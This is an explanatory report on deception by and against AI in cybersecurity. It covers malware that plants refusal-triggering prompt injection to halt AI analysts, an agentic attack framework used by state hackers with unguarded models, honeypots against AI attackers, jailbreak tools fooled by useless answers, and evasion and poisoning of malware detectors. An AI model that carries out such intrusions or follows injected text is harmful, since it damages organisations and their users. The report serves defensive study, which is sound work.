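# Deception by and against AI in cybersecurity

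## How attackers and defenders deceive each other's AI

Deception in cybersecurity means giving an opponent false information to cause a mistake. Attackers disguise malicious programs as harmless ones. Defenders plant fake systems, files or passwords as decoys for intruders to find. Defenders now also use AI to detect and analyse attacks, and attackers use language models with tools to carry out some or all of a break-in. A growing share of the deception therefore targets AI models rather than people or programs with fixed rules.

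Attackers and defenders both exploit the fact that commercial language models refuse to help with certain subjects, because text on such a subject can make a model stop whatever it was doing. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes malware whose author put a request about building a nuclear weapon in a code comment, which an AI analyst reads but the computer skips when it runs the program. Defenders have planted similar text in decoys to halt AI attackers. The attackers' version is an example of what Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls "AI-analysis evasion", which covers any technique that malware authors develop to obstruct automated AI analysis.

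| Who deceives | Whose AI | Typical false signal | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Defensive AI, from a malware classifier to a language model that reads alerts | A malicious file with the features of ordinary software, or text that the model takes as an instruction | The attack passes as harmless, or nobody examines it |
| Defender | An AI attacker | Fake passwords, services and flaws | The intruder sets off an alarm, loses time or attacks a copy |
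| A model under attack | The tool that automates the attack | A false answer that looks like the forbidden one | The tool records a success and stops trying |

The last row is about tools that try, in bulk, to talk chatbots and assistants out of their safety rules. In a typical tool, one model writes the prompts, the target replies, and a judge model scores whether the reply contains what the attacker wanted. If the target returns a plausible but useless answer, the judge may score it as a success.

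### What each side's AI has to read

Defensive AI comes in two main forms. The older is the trained detector, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate malicious input from harmless input. Take one that inspects programs before they run. Software first reduces each file to a list of numbers, its features: the size of the file, the system functions it calls, how random its bytes look, which words appear in it. Training gives each feature a weight. In the simplest design the detector multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

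score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the file counts as malicious if score ≥ t

Here the x's are the features, the w's their weights, b a constant and t the threshold. In an invented example, t is 5 and b is 0. A file gets 4 points for recording keystrokes, 4 for scrambled code and −2 for phrases common in office software. It scores 6, so the detector blocks it. If the file's author adds office phrases until they count for −4, the score falls to 4 and the file passes, though it still records keystrokes. Larger detectors combine features in ways that are much harder to write down, but their verdicts still depend only on the features, and the file's author sets most of those.

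The newer form is the language-model analyst, a language model that reads files, logs or alerts and judges whether they show an attack. It has no fixed list of features. It receives the security team's instructions and the attacker's suspect material as one stream of text and has to tell them apart.

An AI attacker works in a loop. Software sends the model a goal and the output of the last command. The model reasons about that output and chooses the next command, which the software runs before returning the new output. For example, if a scan turns up a login page, the model might ask for the page's source code, find a password that a programmer seems to have left there, and try it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists outward signs of this loop, including fast decisions, quick changes to requests that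 failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials.

A defender can exploit that last habit, because the defender may have written the password. The intruder's only information about the network is what the network returns, just as the analyst's information about the malware is largely what its author put in the file. Both have to use that information, since an analyst cannot judge a file it ignores and an attacker cannot proceed if it rejects every reply. Cross-checking helps to some extent. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ran AI attackers against web applications full of decoys. In one run, the attacker began to treat a page as suspect because it reported success even when asked to contact a closed port, though the evidence for this check came from the same defender as the page.

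False information can also spread inside the attacking system. In ARTEX, the attack framework that Roh and colleagues tested, a planner splits the job and worker agents run the scanners and commands (David, 2026, *ARTEX Honeypots*). The agents share a database that persists from one task to the next. Roh and colleagues found that in 147 of 176 recorded runs, ARTEX's tools returned records of other tasks. They could not establish whether those records helped or misled the attacker.

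### Terms

- *Prompt injection* is text placed in data that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Example: the text that SentinelLabs found in a macOS backdoor with links to North Korea, aimed at AI tools that sort suspicious files, which Mascellino (2026) reported in *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*.
- A *honeypot* is a decoy system or service that has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. Example: a database server on an office network that no employee has a reason to open.
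- A *canary*, or honeytoken, is a fake credential, file or record that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it. Example: a cloud access key in a configuration file that opens nothing and notifies the security team when someone tries it.
- A *fingerprint* is a detail of behaviour that gives away what a system is. Example: the word "artex" in the label that some attack traffic sends to web servers, which the FBI tells defenders to look for.
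- A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Example: ARTEX, which contains no model of its own and works with whichever one its operator connects.

The meaning of "canary" varies a little. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, uses it for a whole honeypot whose job is early warning. Fingerprints give away defenders as well as attackers. The survey cites a study that used 20 signatures, written for the default replies of open-source honeypots, to find over 19,000 of these honeypots on the internet.

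### Honeypots before language models

Bridges and colleagues date honeypots to at least the 1980s, and the best-known early case is Clifford Stoll's. In 1986 Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, followed a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder who was searching for military files. To keep the intruder connected long enough for a telephone trace, Stoll filled an account with invented documents about missile defence. The trace led to a hacker in Hannover who was selling material to the KGB, and Stoll told the story in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). In 1997 Fred Cohen turned the idea into a general tool, the Deception Toolkit. It made an ordinary machine respond as if it had many well-known flaws, and it reserved one network port to announce that deception was in use, in the hope that the announcement alone would deter attackers. The Honeynet Project, which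 Lance Spitzner started in 1999, instead put real computers online for people to break into, so that its volunteers could record what intruders did. The trade-off between the two designs still holds. A simulated honeypot is cheap and safe but easy to recognise, while a real machine is convincing but costs more to run and can do damage once an intruder controls it.

### ARTEX and the arrival of AI attackers

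Microsoft's assessment of attackers' AI agents in *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) was soon out of date. The company's researchers had seen only early experiments, not use at scale, and thought that poor reliability and operational risk were holding attackers back.

In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Roh and colleagues report that criminals and espionage groups were using it by late August. The developer withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse, but this did little to contain it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports archived copies, variants by other programmers, a commercial version, and more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet in early November. Most operators run ARTEX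 with cheap Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's Flash family, which show no observable guardrails when the operator presents the job as penetration testing.

The most widely reported intrusion is at ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other companies' IT. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group first spent four days, ending on October 14, guessing passwords for 327 accounts in eight organisations. This produced more than 151,000 failed logins, including 2,900 in the busiest minute, and did not succeed. The next day the group turned to ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which customers had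 already authorised to enter their Microsoft 365 environments. Stolen Cloud Backup credentials let the attackers use that permission. In some of these environments, the attackers' AI agents then surveyed the directory, added credentials that would let them return, and made changes involving privileged roles.

Microsoft also found that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but in several cases the group went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*).

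The group appears to have tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, each a single customer's separate environment, and to have broken into an unknown share of them. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", but the figure appears to come from Microsoft, which Kapko quotes as saying that the group used ARTEX to "reach" that many tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and it warned that a successful login does not show that anyone took data.

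Other reports support this. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Trent's summary in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), a human operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The agents changed course when blocked and avoided machines running security monitoring software. In one intrusion they used about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) on planning alone. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had used the framework, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, and Onyx Sleet, a North Korean one. Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks, but the FBI's alerts describe the same pattern.

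None of this required new methods of attack. David reports Microsoft's view that ARTEX automates known techniques at machine speed. In tests by Roh and colleagues with no deception in place, it broke into 20 of the 40 web applications in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in another, without being told what the flaws were. The FBI notes that its traffic may well set off alerts, but that defenders have little time to act on them before the attack is over. Defenders who cannot patch within three hours therefore have a reason to keep the attacker occupied elsewhere.

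### The views in dispute

Four views run through the research and the sales material, and a person could hold more than one of them.

- Defensive AI is easily fooled, because whoever writes the malware also writes much of what the detector or the analyst reads.
- AI attackers are easily fooled, to the point where Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, which sells decoys, told Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, that well-placed deception can make them "completely obsolete".
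- An informed attacker sees through deception, since an operator who expects honeypots can instruct the model to look for them.
- Hardening, which means removing real weaknesses by patching flaws and closing leaks, does most of the protecting, and deception adds a little on top.

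## When a false signal works

Whether decoys scare off or attract an attacker depends on how common the decoys are and how much the attacker loses by touching one.

Suppose an attacker can see a number of hosts (machines or services on a network), and a share p of them are decoys. Breaking into a real host is worth V. Touching a decoy costs C, which includes wasted time and the risk that the defender notices and shuts the operation down. An attacker who cannot tell the hosts apart and picks one at random gets a real one with probability 1 − p. Attacking pays if

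(1 − p)V > pC, which is the same as p < V/(V + C)

If an attacker gains as much from a real host (V) as it loses on a decoy (C), it goes ahead as long as fewer than half of the hosts are decoys. If V is nine times C, the limit is 90%. The limit is probably higher for AI attackers, since an operator who can easily restart a failed run from another address loses little on a decoy. Below the limit, decoys don't deter attackers, but they still catch intruders. On a large network where one host in ten is a decoy, an attacker who tries ten hosts at random has a 65% chance of touching at least one decoy (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

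The p in this rule is the attacker's estimate, so a rumour of decoys may be enough to change it. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional penetration testers. Testers who merely heard that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys.

The limit also depends on how hosts look. A defender can make any decoy look busy, but how busy a real server looks depends on its workload. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) model this in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*. If every decoy looks busy but only a share γ of real hosts do, the limit (in the notation used here) falls to γV/(γV + C), because looking busy now mildly suggests that a host is a decoy. With V = C and γ = 0.5, the limit drops from a half to a third. Just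 above the limit, the attacker in their model still attacks every idle-looking host but only some of the busy-looking ones.

### Testing a host first

Attackers can also check a host before they commit to it, for instance by trying a nonsense password, which some honeypots accept. Say the test catches a share t of the decoys and wrongly flags a share f of the real hosts. Out of all hosts, p(1 − t) are decoys that pass and (1 − p)(1 − f) are real hosts that pass. The chance that a host which passes is a decoy is therefore

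p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Cordeiro and colleagues measured both rates for AI attackers. They found that t was 0.19 without knowledge of honeypot fingerprints and 0.97 with it, and that f was 0.007. Among 1,000 hosts, half of them decoys, the uninformed attacker would clear 405 decoys and about 496 real hosts as real. Decoys would then make up 45% of the hosts it cleared, only slightly below the initial 50%. The informed attacker would clear only 15 decoys, which would make up 3% of the hosts it cleared.

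Under the decision rule, attacking the hosts that pass stops being worthwhile once the number of decoys per real host exceeds (1 − f)V / [(1 − t)C]. If V = C, these rates mean that it takes about 1.2 decoys per real host to deter the uninformed attacker and about 33 to deter the informed one. Few companies will run 33 fake servers for every real one, so decoys will mostly fail to deter an attacker who knows the fingerprints.

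The value of f comes from a single real SSH service (SSH is the standard way to log in to a machine remotely), and a network full of old or oddly configured equipment could produce many more false flags. The formula also treats hosts as independent, but twenty copies of the same honeypot software tend to pass or fail together. Testing usually involves contact with the host, so a good test spares the attacker the wasted effort in C but may still expose them. Cordeiro and colleagues' attacker, for example, scanned ports, tried logins and sent protocol requests, any of which could set off an alarm on a honeypot.

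### Disguise in both directions

So far the defender has had no choice about how a host looks. Game theorists add that choice with a signalling game, in which a sender with private information sends a message, and a receiver updates a belief and acts. The defender is the sender and knows which hosts are decoys, and each host's appearance is the message. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

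In a *separating* equilibrium, decoys and real hosts look different, so the attacker can tell them apart. In a *pooling* equilibrium, they look the same, so the attacker can rely only on p. In a *hybrid* equilibrium, appearances give the attacker some information, but not enough to be sure.

*A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) models a defender who can disguise decoys as real systems or real systems as decoys. This game has pooling and hybrid equilibria but no separating equilibrium, in which appearances would reveal which systems are real, according to the survey *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017). If attackers could trust appearances, the defender would gain by swapping them, and attackers would then stop trusting them. This result depends on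 disguise being free. In a later model by Çeker and co-authors, also covered in the survey, each disguise has a cost, and separating equilibria appear for some values of the costs. A defender will leave a decoy looking like a decoy if the cost of making it convincing exceeds the benefit of the deception.

Making real systems look like decoys is less familiar, and it works best on attackers who know the fingerprints. In the test, it raises f. Suppose the informed attacker faces 500 decoys and 500 real hosts, and the defender plants honeypot fingerprints on half of the real ones. The attacker now flags 485 decoys and about 250 real hosts, so a flagged host has a 66% chance of being a decoy. An attacker with V = C skips all the flagged hosts, which leaves half of the real systems alone. An attacker for whom V is three times C accepts up to a 75% chance of a decoy, and so attacks the flagged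 hosts anyway. If every real host carried the fingerprints, neither attacker could use them to tell decoys from real hosts, and both would be back to guessing.

Most disguises leak. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, give the attacker a detector that raises an alarm on 90% of disguised hosts and, wrongly, on 30% of undisguised ones. With their payoffs, the best strategies depend on the share of honeypots:

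- Below 19%, the attacker ignores the detector and attacks everything. Even a host that sets off the alarm is more likely than not to be worth the risk.
- Between 19% and 67%, both sides randomise. At 28%, for example, the defender fakes activity on about half of the honeypots and makes about 9% of the real systems look idle. The attacker believes appearances when there is no alarm and usually disbelieves them when there is one.

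A defender can benefit when an attacker gets better at detecting honeypots. When 10% of the hosts are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores its alarms and attacks every real system. An attacker with a good detector acts on the alarms and spares some real systems because some alarms are false. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to remove every clue to a deception, because a visible clue can deter attackers.

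### Flooding the defender with alerts

The same arithmetic applies when the defender reads the signals. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 produces about three alerts a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alerts a day, and only 2% of all alerts are real.

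An attacker can do this damage without touching the detector, by causing harmless events that look hostile. If A alerts come from real attacks, B from ordinary activity and N from planted events, then

share of alerts that are real = A / (A + B + N)

With A = 2 and B = 1, the share of alerts that are real is 67%. Planting 97 false alerts lowers it to 2%, and planting 997 lowers it to 0.2%. At 0.2%, investigating an alert is still worthwhile if a missed intrusion costs more than 500 times as much as an inquiry, which a serious breach easily does. But staff time is limited, and a team that can investigate only 50 of the 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, has a 5% chance of reaching any particular real one. Operators may stop trusting the alerts even sooner. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings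 are false, though nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical security centre at a large company may already receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. To reduce the share of real alerts from 49% to 5%, an attacker would have to plant about 150,000 false ones a week, or one every four seconds, which is easy to do with a script.

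*RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, since it exhausts people's attention rather than a machine's capacity. The drawback for the attacker is that a flood is conspicuous. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) points out that noise from outside exposes the sender's address and is easy to block, while noise from a machine the attacker already controls can bury the traces of the original break-in. Defenders can also cap the rate of alerts. The method in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) does this but still lets through alerts that fit together as steps of a known attack path. That should stop crude floods, though an attacker who knew the paths could presumably imitate them.

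### Misleading a defender who learns

Defenders also study attackers, and an attacker who knows this can act deceptively to mislead them. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how, using an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker values target A at 3 and target B at 1, while the defender loses 1 if either is successfully attacked. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

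| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The defender chooses how often to guard each target, and the attacker sees the pattern and attacks one. Against an honest attacker, the defender's best plan is to guard A three quarters of the time. Either target is then worth ¾ to the attacker (¼ × 3 for A, ¾ × 1 for B). In the model, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, here by attacking A, so the defender loses ¼ on average.

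But the defender has to learn the attacker's values by trying different patterns and watching how the attacker responds. Suppose the attacker always responds as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker goes for A, as before, and now gets ½ × 3 = 1½, twice the payoff from responding honestly. The defender's loss also doubles, to ½.

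Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by steering the defender to the plan that is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that plan without observing anyone, so it gains nothing by learning. A company that moves its decoys to wherever intruders went last month could be misled in a similar way. A group could make a few low-effort attacks on the file servers, wait for the company to move its decoys there, and then attack the backups.

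The remedy is to deviate slightly from the plan that appears best. If the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who keeps up the pretence has to attack B, for a payoff of about ½, which is less than the attacker would have got by being honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a ranger who faces one of two kinds of poacher. One kind gains by imitating the other, until the ranger adjusts the patrols so that the imitator ends up at the wrong reserve. The adjustment lowers the ranger's payoff against the honest kind by 0.005 but raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to about 0.25.

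How much this matters depends on whom the attacker can imitate. In randomly generated games, Gan, Guo and colleagues found that a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little, unless the attacker could pose as one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. In that case the defender lost a great deal, and a defender would be unwise to rule out such an attacker. Their analysis also assumes that the attacker never stops pretending. A real intruder can stop once the decoys have moved, which would reveal the deception but might gain the intruder more.

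### Beliefs and actions

All of these models assume that attackers act on what they believe, but an AI attacker may not. A language model can write that a host looks like a honeypot and then attack it with the next command. If it recognises a share t of decoys and still attacks a share a of those, it attacks (1 − t) + at of all decoys. With t = 0.97 and a hypothetical a = 0.5, it attacks 51.5% of decoys, compared with 3% for an attacker that avoids every decoy it recognises.

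C, the loss from getting caught, is also less clear for a machine. The operator bears that loss when a defender discovers an intrusion, but the instructions for the model choosing the commands may mention only the target. Unless the operator adds the loss to those instructions, the model may not consider it.

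## The case that trained detectors can be fooled

Unlike an AI attacker, a trained detector always acts on its own verdict. Attackers can make that verdict wrong through *evasion*, which changes the input the detector classifies, or *poisoning*, which changes the examples it learns from so that it later misclassifies files nobody has altered.

### Evading a spam filter

Much of the early research on evasion dealt with spam. A naive Bayes filter, a common early design, gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of spam that contains the word to the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Here is an invented filter that has weights for five words and blocks any message scoring 2 or more.

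| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 4% | 0.2% | +3.0 |
| click | 20% | 5% | +1.4 |
| free | 30% | 10% | +1.1 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.6 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.1 |

A message with "refinance", "click" and "free" scores 5.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" at the bottom, the score falls to 3.4. Adding "attached" as well lowers it to 1.8, and the message passes with its sales pitch intact. The weights are all correct. "Meeting" is eight times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, but that figure comes from mail written by people who were not trying to get past a filter.

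*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a formal game between a filter and a spammer. The researchers tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for disguise. For each message, it works out which spam a sensible spammer would have turned into that message, and includes the probability of that spam in its calculation. This filter missed only 93, but it had the large advantage of being given the spammer's exact costs and strategy.

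The spammer in that game also knew the filter's weights, which real spammers rarely do. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed that an attacker can learn enough about the weights by sending test messages. The attacker starts with a message that passes and changes one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which gives a message that is only just spam. The attacker then adds other words to that message one by one, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight.

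Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this takes, using filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spam was already full of them. But an attacker who sent no test messages could get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter by adding 112 words that are common in news articles or online discussions and rare in spam. An attacker who used about 62,000 test messages to find the best words needed only 29. The other filter in the study, which tunes all its weights together, missed 31% less ordinary spam, but an attacker who could test it needed only 9 words. A detector's accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist attack.

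### Changing a program without breaking it

Programs are harder to disguise than emails or photographs because one wrong byte can crash a program, while a photograph with a few changed pixels is still a photograph. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) explains that the altered file must still run and do its harm. An attacker who works out which features would fool the detector may also find that no working program can have them.

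Attackers get around this mostly by adding content to the file. They can append bytes to the end of a Windows program, put harmless text in the gaps between its sections, or add whole sections copied from ordinary software, all without changing what the program does. MAB-Malware, a tool described in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), tries such changes one after another until the file evades detection, then removes the unnecessary ones. It can also replace some instructions with equivalent ones. Its developers claim success rates of 74% to 97% against open-source trained detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial antivirus products.

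*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tests whether malware can evade detection by listing system functions it doesn't use. Every Windows program lists the system functions it may call, and adding unused ones doesn't break the program. The researchers trained a detector on these lists from 3,799 programs, and it caught 87.5% of malware. When they added 20 functions to each malicious file's list, it caught 30%. Nearly all the files that got through also passed as the type of harmless software the researchers had chosen. A detector that reads only these lists is easy to fool, but the method also worked against commercial products. On VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines, the number of engines flagging a file fell by 54.5% on average.

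The best-known case outside the laboratory came in July 2019, when the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way around CylancePROTECT, BlackBerry's AI-based antivirus product. Skylight Cyber's researchers had noticed that the product's model was strongly biased in favour of a video game. They copied text strings from the game's program file and appended them to malware, which often made the product classify it as harmless. The strings acted like the words with large negative weights in the spam example. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) later identified the game as Rocket League and added that many others worked just as well.

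Accounts differ on how often the trick succeeded. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's figure of close to 90% of 384 malicious files, while SecurityWeek gives the figure as over 83%. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that Cylance's own tests found 50%. It considered the effort low at either rate because an attacker did not have to rewrite the malware. BlackBerry (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and affected one of the product's components in certain circumstances. Within days it had corrected the scoring in its cloud service and promised an update for customers' machines. In September, Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition.

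### Poisoning a worm filter

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could write rules to block them, so researchers built systems that wrote the rules automatically. A first detector, either slow or crude, sorted network traffic into suspicious and harmless. A learning algorithm then looked for strings of bytes that appeared in every suspicious sample, and a fast filter blocked any traffic that contained all of those strings.

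The worm's author supplies those samples, and so becomes what Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), call a "malicious teacher". In one of their attacks, the author prepares α meaningless strings and puts each of them into any given copy of the worm with probability p. After the learner has captured s copies, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in every one of them by chance. The learner takes these to be essential and writes them into the rule. A new copy that lacks even one of them gets through, so the share of new copies that the rule misses is

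1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, a rule based on 10 captured copies misses 85% of new ones. A rule based on 100 copies still misses 70%, and one based on about 500 misses 15%, but by then the worm has spread. Newsome and colleagues calculated that such attacks would let a worm reach 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph, one of these rule-writing systems, could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. Checking the labels would not have helped, because every sample in this attack is a real worm with the correct label.

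Polygraph is not the only system with this weakness. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song derived lower bounds on how long any learner that extracts patterns this way takes to reach a correct rule when an adversary supplies the samples.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how an attacker can also turn a filter against its owner. Many signature-generation systems flagged traffic by its behavior, such as one machine opening too many connections, but wrote the filtering rule from the traffic's content. An attacker could behave like a worm while sending text that is common in legitimate requests. The system would then write a rule against that text, and the filter would block real users.

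Defenders can test each new rule on stored normal traffic and discard it if it blocks any. Chung and Mok (2007) devised two further attacks that get past this check when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Newsome and colleagues point out that stored traffic may also lack content that has since become common. A rule that blocks this week's most popular page could pass a test on last month's traffic.

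### Poisoning malware detectors through their labels

Malware detectors still learn from material that attackers can supply. Developers need hundreds of thousands of labelled files, and many take the labels from antivirus engines, often through VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, exploit a difference between antivirus engines and trained detectors. An engine often recognises malware by a few bytes, while a trained detector assesses the whole file. If an attacker changes those bytes, the engine's verdict flips, but the file looks almost the same to the trained detector.

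To find the bytes, the researchers overwrote part of a malicious file, scanned it again, and used the result to narrow the search. Finding each position took about 19 scans. Once the engine labeled the file harmless, they made up to 99 slightly different versions, each with the same false label, and added them to a detector's training data. The detector then learned to classify files of this kind as harmless, and it passed the original malware. The altered files never have to run, so the constraint that makes evasion difficult hardly applies.

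The researchers also did the reverse, inserting bytes from malware into harmless programs so that detectors would learn to block the unmodified programs, much as in an allergy attack. One target was the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

The test used 241,070 Windows files, 13 antivirus engines, and eight detectors that read files in six ways. With 100 poisoned files for each of 60 targets, the detectors misjudged 92% of the targets on average. With five poisoned files per target, which together made up 0.22% of the training data, they misjudged 56%. The detectors worked almost exactly as well as before on other files, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. The attack still succeeded on 82% to 87% of the targets when the researchers tried six published defences against poisoning, most of which discard training files that look abnormal.

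This experiment differs from an attack on a real product in two ways. First, it assumes that the poisoned files reach the training data, while a real developer may remove duplicates, check where files came from, or rescan them later. Second, VirusTotal has many more engines to fool. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files to it. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to about 26, well above the ten or so at which developers commonly label a file malicious. For the malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, still far too many for a harmless label. This is good evidence that an attacker could get an innocent program labelled as malware on VirusTotal, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could get malware labelled as harmless.

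### Defences and their limits

*Adversarial training* means adding disguised attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. In the spam example, suppose spammers use "meeting" until it appears in 10% of spam. At the next training, its weight rises from −2.1 to +0.2, and the word no longer helps them. Lowd and Meek found that retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, but the new test messages used the same word lists as the retraining data, and spammers can switch to other words. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Spammers dropped the words that had stopped working, those words came to count as harmless again, and the spammers went back to them. The filter built to handle disguise had to keep adapting, but it did much better than an ordinary one in every round.

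Frequent retraining also gives attackers more opportunities to poison the data. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* explains that the same disguised file works as adversarial training if it is labelled "malicious" and as poison if labelled "harmless". *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) found the same in a small test with 12,500 files. When mislabelled files made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. With correct labels, its performance remained stable. The drop probably overstates the damage, because false alarms also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector ranked files by suspicion almost as well as before. The defender could therefore have recovered some of the loss by lowering the threshold for flagging a file.

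Using several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. Three detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if the same attacks fooled all three. The eight detectors in Yang and colleagues' test read files in very different ways, yet the same poison worked on all of them because they had learned from the same labels. Dolejš and colleagues screened new training files with three models, each looking at different features, and kept a file only if all three agreed. This removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but one model alone caught 94.2%, so the other two added little. The screen also rejected about 15% of the clean data. The largest drop in detection came from files with only two small additions, not from the heavily altered ones.

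In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a layered detector like those in commercial products. The first layer was a set of 236 fixed rules that look for known byte patterns, the second was a trained model that analyzed the file, and the third was a trained model that classified the program by what it did in a simulated copy of Windows. They disguised 700 malware samples by adding content from harmless software or extra bytes at the end. The fixed rules stopped about 75% of these attacks when the attacker did not know the rules, and about 25% when the attacker did. These rules were the oldest technique in the system and gave the most protection, but much of that protection depended on secrecy. Vendors often store such rules on customers' machines, where an attacker can extract them.

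*Behavioural evidence* should be harder to fake, but a detector has to observe the behaviour in time. Ransomware can carry any amount of text from a video game, but it eventually has to encrypt files. Worms have a similar constraint. Newsome and colleagues note that the flaw a worm exploits determines some of the bytes it must send. A rule based on those bytes alone would be hard to evade. However, malware can check whether it is running in a test environment and do nothing until it has left, and test environments stop watching after a while because running every program takes a lot of computing. In Ponte and colleagues' system, the behavioural layer stopped few of the attacks that got past the other two layers, and only when the researchers had trained it on all their data. Sending every uncertain or apparently harmless file through it took at least four seconds per file on average. Even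 the few detections may give too favourable a picture, since the researchers did not attack the behavioural layer directly and knew of no stable public tools for doing so.

A defender can also make it less useful for an attacker to add harmless features. If no word in the spam filter had a negative weight, adding words could never lower a message's score. But the filter would raise more false alarms, because it could no longer count "meeting" in a message's favour. Lowd and Meek tried a milder version that kept the weights of one filter small. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the researchers expected that shrinking the weights much further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

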